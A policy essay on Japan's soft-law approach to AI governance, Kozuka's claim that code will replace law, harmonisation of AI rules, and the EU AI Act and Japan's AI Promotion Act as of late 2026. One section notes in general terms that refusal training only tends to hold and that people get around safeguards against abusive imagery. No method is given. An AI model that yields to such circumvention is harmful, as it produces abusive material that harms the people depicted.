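Fumio Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University, thought the principles needed to be backed by legislation. In a January 2020 article for the same Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications journal, he predicted an "AI principles boom". About ten Japanese companies had published principles by then, and he expected many more to follow, often by copying others, for fear of being left behind.

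He had seen this happen with privacy policies. Many Japanese companies published identical ones, and some had once left in the name of the company they copied from. Japanese law did not require these policies, and a company did not break the law merely by failing to follow its own. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat such a failure as a deceptive practice and take action.

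Shimpo proposed a basic law that would promote emerging technologies and set out the main AI principles. He also suggested that the law require companies to publish their own principles, so that regulators could act when a company did not follow them. He presented the law as a way to encourage technology, partly because the robot principles he published in 2015 had drawn complaints that regulation would discourage developers. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a framework law of roughly this type, but it has no penalties.

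His proposal avoids much of the difficulty Kozuka sees in law. Parliament would not have to define a fair algorithm, because the regulator would only compare what a company does with what it promised. But companies might respond by promising less. A law could prevent this by setting a minimum for these promises, but its drafters would then have to put the norms into words after all.

Wright goes further, arguing that the Japanese principles have no means of enforcement and calling them "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to put off regulation or real change. He points out that women made up less than 14 percent of the members who wrote the Social Principles, which look forward to a society without gender barriers. One of his interviewees also recalled a proposal, in line with Japan's pacifist constitution, to rule out military uses of AI. The council dropped it to keep the text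 acceptable abroad. These facts are good evidence of how the drafters worked and what they left out, but Wright did not study whether companies changed their behaviour, and his three interviews would not have been enough to find out.

### Do companies follow the guidelines?

Kyoko Yoshinaga, also of Keio University, argues in her 2025 commentary for NBR that Japanese companies tend to follow government guidelines even without a legal duty, because they know that ignoring them could damage their reputation, lose them government support or bring on stricter rules. Large companies often sit on the commissions that write the guidelines, which informally commits them to the result. The expert group behind METI's 2021 report, for example, included members from NTT Data, Panasonic, Microsoft Japan and the insurer Tokio Marine.

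Yoshinaga says many technology companies were following the earlier AI guidelines before the government merged them in 2024, but she gives no figures. Her reasons are plausible for a large company that deals with ministries every year. They apply less well to a start-up with no reputation to lose or a small supplier the public has never heard of. She accepts that the system depends on trust, and that the government may need stronger rules if companies do not act responsibly.

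The economy ministry's experts were less confident in 2021. They recommended that Japan rely mainly on soft law and concluded that binding rules for all AI systems were unnecessary for the time being. They also proposed more practical, non-binding guidelines to help companies apply the broad principles. The ministry recorded that some in industry feared a checklist would become a "de facto obligation", while the experts feared that companies would have too little incentive to use the guidelines at all. Both fears may be right, even though they seem to contradict each other, if established companies feel bound by official guidance and newer or smaller ones do not.

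One remedy the group mentioned was to give companies that respect the principles extra points when they bid for government contracts. The government took a step in this direction in May 2025, when its Digital Agency issued a guideline that applies the principles in the current AI Guidelines for Business to the state's own purchases of generative AI. This resembles Kozuka's plan for supply chains, with the state as the customer. It gives companies that sell to the government a commercial reason to comply, but it doesn't affect other companies.

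METI's experts also suggested surveying companies to find out how many use the guidelines and why others do not. The results would be more informative than general claims about Japanese business culture, especially if researchers checked what companies do as well as what they report.

Japan is far from alone in preferring soft law. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined rules relevant to general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks) in jurisdictions with no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions had a binding duty for developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate AI had the power to act on what they found. The study does not measure compliance,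 so it cannot show whether companies obey guidelines more readily in Japan than elsewhere. But it makes Japan's choice look less peculiar to Japanese culture, since governments with very different relations to business have made the same choice.

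## Whether code replaces law, and whether rules should be harmonised

Near the end of his 2019 article (p. 329), Kozuka predicts that as the use of AI spreads, the role of law "as a mechanism of implementation will shrink and be substituted by the code". Code can make disobedience impossible, whereas companies can ignore soft law and can break hard law if they are willing to risk the penalty. Larsson quotes this prediction and finds it particularly relevant to large online platforms, where software applies policies automatically.

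The phrase "mechanism of implementation" limits the claim. Legislators make rules, and courts and regulators put them into effect. Kozuka expects code to take over much of the work of putting rules into effect. He does not say that programmers will choose the rules, although in practice they may end up choosing some.

### Lessig's four constraints

Kozuka refers here to the American law professor Lawrence Lessig. A judge had mocked the idea of a "law of cyberspace" by comparing it to a "law of the horse". Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, answered that the internet shows something general about how societies control behaviour. He describes four constraints:

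- *Law* threatens punishment by the state, for example for driving above the speed limit.
- *Norms* threaten punishment by a community, such as disapproval of someone who tells racist jokes.
- *Markets* work through price.
- *Architecture* is the physical world as people find it or have built it. Nobody can see through walls, which limits snooping.

The internet's architecture is code, meaning the software and hardware that determine how it works. A website that requires a password keeps strangers out without the threat of punishment. The four constraints act together and may support or undermine one another.

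Privacy is one of Lessig's main examples. If a guard wrote down a shopper's name at the door and an employee followed her around with a stopwatch, she would notice and could leave. An online shop can collect the same information without her knowing, so she has no real chance to refuse.

Many people at the time thought the internet's nature prevented governments from regulating it. Lessig replied that the internet has no fixed nature, because people designed it and a government can push them to design it differently. In his account, code is often an instrument of law as well as an alternative to it, which already makes "substituted" look too strong.

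### Privacy by design

Suppose an online shop uses AI to recommend products and records everything its customers look at. A law could forbid the shop from keeping these records for more than a month. Customers could criticise the shop publicly, or move to a competitor that collects less. Or the shop's engineers could program the system to delete every record after a month. This would protect customers without requiring them to discover that the shop had kept their data, complain and win.

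This is privacy by design. In 2018, Kozuka reported the widely accepted view that technical design would protect privacy, safety and security more effectively than any legal rule. But someone still has to set the limit at a month and make the shop comply, since the records are valuable and the shop would probably prefer to keep them.

Kozuka saw this gap, writing in the same paper that the enforcement of "by design" requirements, and the consequences for a developer who fails to meet them, were "seldom discussed". European legislators had already addressed both for personal data. Since May 2018 the GDPR has required organisations to build data protection into their systems, and an authority can use ordinary law to fine those that do not. In November 2022 the Irish authority fined Meta €265 million under this rule, after the company's code had failed to stop outsiders from using its contact-finding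 tools to collect the details of about 533 million Facebook users.

### The people behind the code

Some legal theorists have gone further than Kozuka. William Lucy has written of the "death of law". Roger Brownsword gives the example of a golf cart that steers by satellite and cannot leave its permitted path. A golfer can obey, question or break a rule against driving on the grass, but with this cart he has no rule to obey. Brownsword concludes that such a control is not a norm.

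Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, reply that the cart still has a designer and an owner, who can obey or break rules about how to build and use it. The law constrains many golfers by regulating a few companies. They think the basic character of law would change only if nobody were responsible for what the technology does to people, which they regard as hypothetical.

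Their argument fits Kozuka's later work on corporate governance better than his own prediction does. If code carries out more rules, it matters more who in a company approved the code. The artificial Misora Hibari troubled him because no one had clearly taken responsibility for the performance.

Ződi and Bódig also help to show that Kozuka's prediction is more likely to come true for rules that specify how to comply, such as a duty to fit a certain type of fire alarm, than for rules that leave this open, such as a duty to avoid injuring people through carelessness. Modern states make many rules of the first kind, and engineers can turn them into checklists and then into software. Even then, "by design" rules usually also require organisational measures, such as allowing only certain staff to enter the server room.

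Putting a rule into code also makes it harder for the people affected to contest it. Ződi and Bódig cite Mireille Hildebrandt's point that modern law depends on written text, which people can interpret in different ways and argue about. The rejected job applicant could argue before a judge that it is unfair to count a career break against her, but she cannot argue with the software that gave her a low score. She needs a person with the power to overrule it, and a legal rule that gives her access to that person.

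### Safeguards that can fail

A recent change to the EU AI Act shows how closely law and code can work together. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended to produce such material, and other systems if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

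Possible measures include removing such images from the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. The legislators expected some people to get around these measures. A provider that learns of this must take reasonable corrective action. A person who deliberately uses a system to make such images breaks the law even if the system had no safeguards.

Kozuka was right that code would take on more of law's role. But regulators now have to decide which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate" for each system by comparing them with the state of the art. This gives lawyers a new and probably difficult task.

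With AI, code is often a less reliable means of control than in Lessig's examples. A program written to delete records after a month will normally do so every time, but a model trained to refuse certain requests only tends to refuse them, and may comply when someone asks in an unusual way.

Kozuka's description of AI supports the same conclusion. In his post for the ECGI, he explains that people find it hard to review how a deep-learning system reached a decision, and harder still to control the system, particularly if it keeps learning after delivery. He discusses a framework from Singapore that offers three arrangements: a person makes the final decision, AI decides alone, or a person supervises and can step in. A company should choose based on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. When AI decides alone, the company relies entirely on the code, so this arrangement needs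 the most reliable safeguards.

Some code makes other rules easier to apply without preventing anything itself. Under the AI Act, AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks. Anthropic says that readers will not be able to tell its watermarked text from other text, and that it plans to offer users a tool to detect the marks, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). A student could still hand in an essay written by AI, but her teacher could check for the marks and apply the school's rule against cheating. Lessig made a similar point about age. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, but a website cannot, so a law against selling pornography to children is much harder to apply online.

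Kozuka's prediction therefore holds best for precise rules that ordinary software can carry out reliably. For many of the most important AI rules, such as those against discrimination, law is needed to specify the safeguards, check them and deal with their failures.

### When states agree on common rules

Code crosses borders more easily than law does, so Kozuka also asks whether countries should harmonise their AI rules. Larsson does not report his answer, but in a 2018 paper Kozuka said that any safe harbour guidelines offer developers should be the same internationally, because people will use AI systems worldwide. A developer gains little from following Japanese guidelines if a foreign regulator or court ignores them.

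Kozuka had already written about harmonisation in general in *The Economic Implications of Uniformity in Law* (2007). The paper starts with the jurist Ernst Zitelmann, who argued in 1888 that the laws of all "civilised" nations would converge because their policy goals were becoming the same. They largely did not. Kozuka uses simple economic models to work out when a state would benefit from adopting a uniform law. The paper covers private law, such as contracts and transport, but the reasoning is useful for AI as well.

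In the simplest case, states benefit from having the same rule, whatever it is. Kozuka's example is driving on the left or the right. If two states choose the same side, each gains 10, and if they choose different sides, each loses 5, so matching leaves each state 15 better off. Japan and continental Europe still drive on different sides, presumably because the burden of switching would outweigh the benefit.

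States may also adopt a uniform law because it is better than their own. This works when their policy preferences match, but Kozuka thinks they usually differ.

A state may even benefit from a uniform law that is worse than its own, if the uniform law keeps out a foreign law that is worse still. Kozuka imagines a seller who wants a contract to fall under the law of State B, because that law releases sellers from their obligations on very generous terms in one case out of a hundred. The table shows the average benefit to each party under each law.

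| Law that governs the contract | Seller | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 298 | 502 | 800 |
| State B | 307 | 198 | 505 |
| Uniform law | 299 | 302 | 601 |

The seller gains only 9 by insisting on State B's law instead of State A's, while the buyer loses 304. If the seller has more bargaining power, the uniform law is better than State B's law for the buyer and for the two of them together, although State A's law would be better still.

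Each case has a counterpart in AI. Watermarks resemble the traffic rule, because a detector is more useful if it can read every company's marks, and the choice of format matters less. A common minimum for safety could resemble the uniform law in the table, if developers would otherwise move to the country with the weakest rules. But whether employers should have to test recruitment software before using it is a policy question, and Kozuka's theory gives little reason to expect countries to agree on it. His finding that Japan starts from social goals and Europe from individual rights is a further reason to doubt that they will.

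Harmonisation has drawbacks too. Kozuka notes that a widely adopted convention becomes hard to amend, which is a serious problem for a technology that changes as fast as AI. States also lose the chance to compete by trying different rules, although he adds that nobody has shown how well such competition works.

He particularly criticises compromises that negotiators reach through vague wording, arguing that they hide a policy conflict instead of resolving it. This may be the best warning in his earlier work about lists of AI principles, since governments can all agree that AI should be "human-centric" while disagreeing about what a company owes to a rejected applicant.

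### Common principles, different laws

*Idiosyncrasies of Japan and Asia towards the Harmonisation of Law* describes Japan's approach to uniform law as selective. Kozuka therefore considers Japan's campaign for international AI principles exceptional. The drafters of the AI R&D Guidelines left out any reference to Japan's supposed love of robots. Kozuka observes that such cultural references would have been useless, or a hindrance, to a country that wanted to lead a global debate.

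In his post for the ECGI, Kozuka writes that the idea of human-centred AI won support around the world and led to the OECD's AI Principles of 2019, but countries then chose different legal forms. The EU worked on a binding regulation because it believed that voluntary commitments were not enough. Japan concentrated on getting industry to apply the principles, and Singapore took a similar course. The post is undated, but he wrote it while the AI Act was still a proposal.

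Kozuka presents this as a disagreement about how to put shared principles into practice. That is reasonable but incomplete, because a principle's legal form also affects its content. For example, a principle of fairness means more to an applicant who can enforce it.

### The EU's rules in December 2026

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but most of its duties started later. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the Digital Omnibus changes.

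| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on certain uses of AI, and duties on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules for chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material; the end of extra time to add machine-readable marks for systems already on the market in August |
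| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The duties for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026 but were postponed, so the rejected applicant has to rely mainly on the older laws for another year.

The delay arose partly because the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed an August 2025 deadline for the technical standards. The European Commission explained that standards are voluntary but decisive for legal certainty, because companies use them to see what they must do, and authorities use them to see what they must check. Legislators can require a fair and safe design, but engineers need to know what that means for a particular system. The Omnibus also softened the duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now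 must take measures to support staff learning.

The law already has considerable force over the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce the risks it poses to society at large. According to the Commission, its AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information and access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn.

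The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", and most of the providers concerned have signed a voluntary code of practice that helps them meet their duties. This resembles the state-induced self-regulation that Kozuka describes in Japan, except that the Commission can impose a fine if the dialogue fails.

### Japan's rules in December 2026

Japan has had its own AI law since 2025, so having a statute no longer distinguishes Europe from Japan. The AI Promotion Act set up a headquarters for AI policy under the prime minister and requires the government to adopt a basic plan. Under the Act, the government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance and advice, but it cannot fine them.

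Article 13 calls for guidelines in line with international norms, so Japanese law includes a modest form of harmonisation. The government issued these guidelines in December 2025. Version 1.2 of the separate AI Guidelines for Business followed in March 2026, and the current basic plan dates from July 2026.

Soft law has at least been easy to revise. Japanese officials can update their guidelines without going back to parliament, whereas the EU needed a new regulation to change the dates in an earlier one.

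### What the Hiroshima Process harmonises

Japan used its 2023 G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima AI Process, the nearest thing Japan and the EU have to a common framework. That October the G7 leaders, together with the EU, agreed on eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems. Under the code, developers should test their systems for risks before and after release, protect them against theft and attack, publish the systems' capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, and find ways to mark AI-generated content. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to the same set of questions about how they follow the code.

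The Process therefore harmonises what governments expect of a small group of developers, and how those developers report on it. Each country still decides whether to make any of this binding, who supervises it, what the penalties are and who pays for harm. The principles explicitly allow jurisdictions to implement them in different ways. This avoids some of the false agreement that Kozuka criticised in 2007, but it does not give developers the common safe harbour he wanted in 2018, so a company that follows the code fully can still be fined in Europe.

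Code may bring Japan and the EU closer together than their laws do. The AI Act applies to foreign companies, including Japanese ones, that sell their AI systems in the EU. A company that builds watermarking into a model for its European customers may find it cheaper to leave it on everywhere, which would give people in Japan a safeguard that Japanese law does not require. But the company may also switch watermarking off outside Europe, and nothing in the Hiroshima Process would prevent that.
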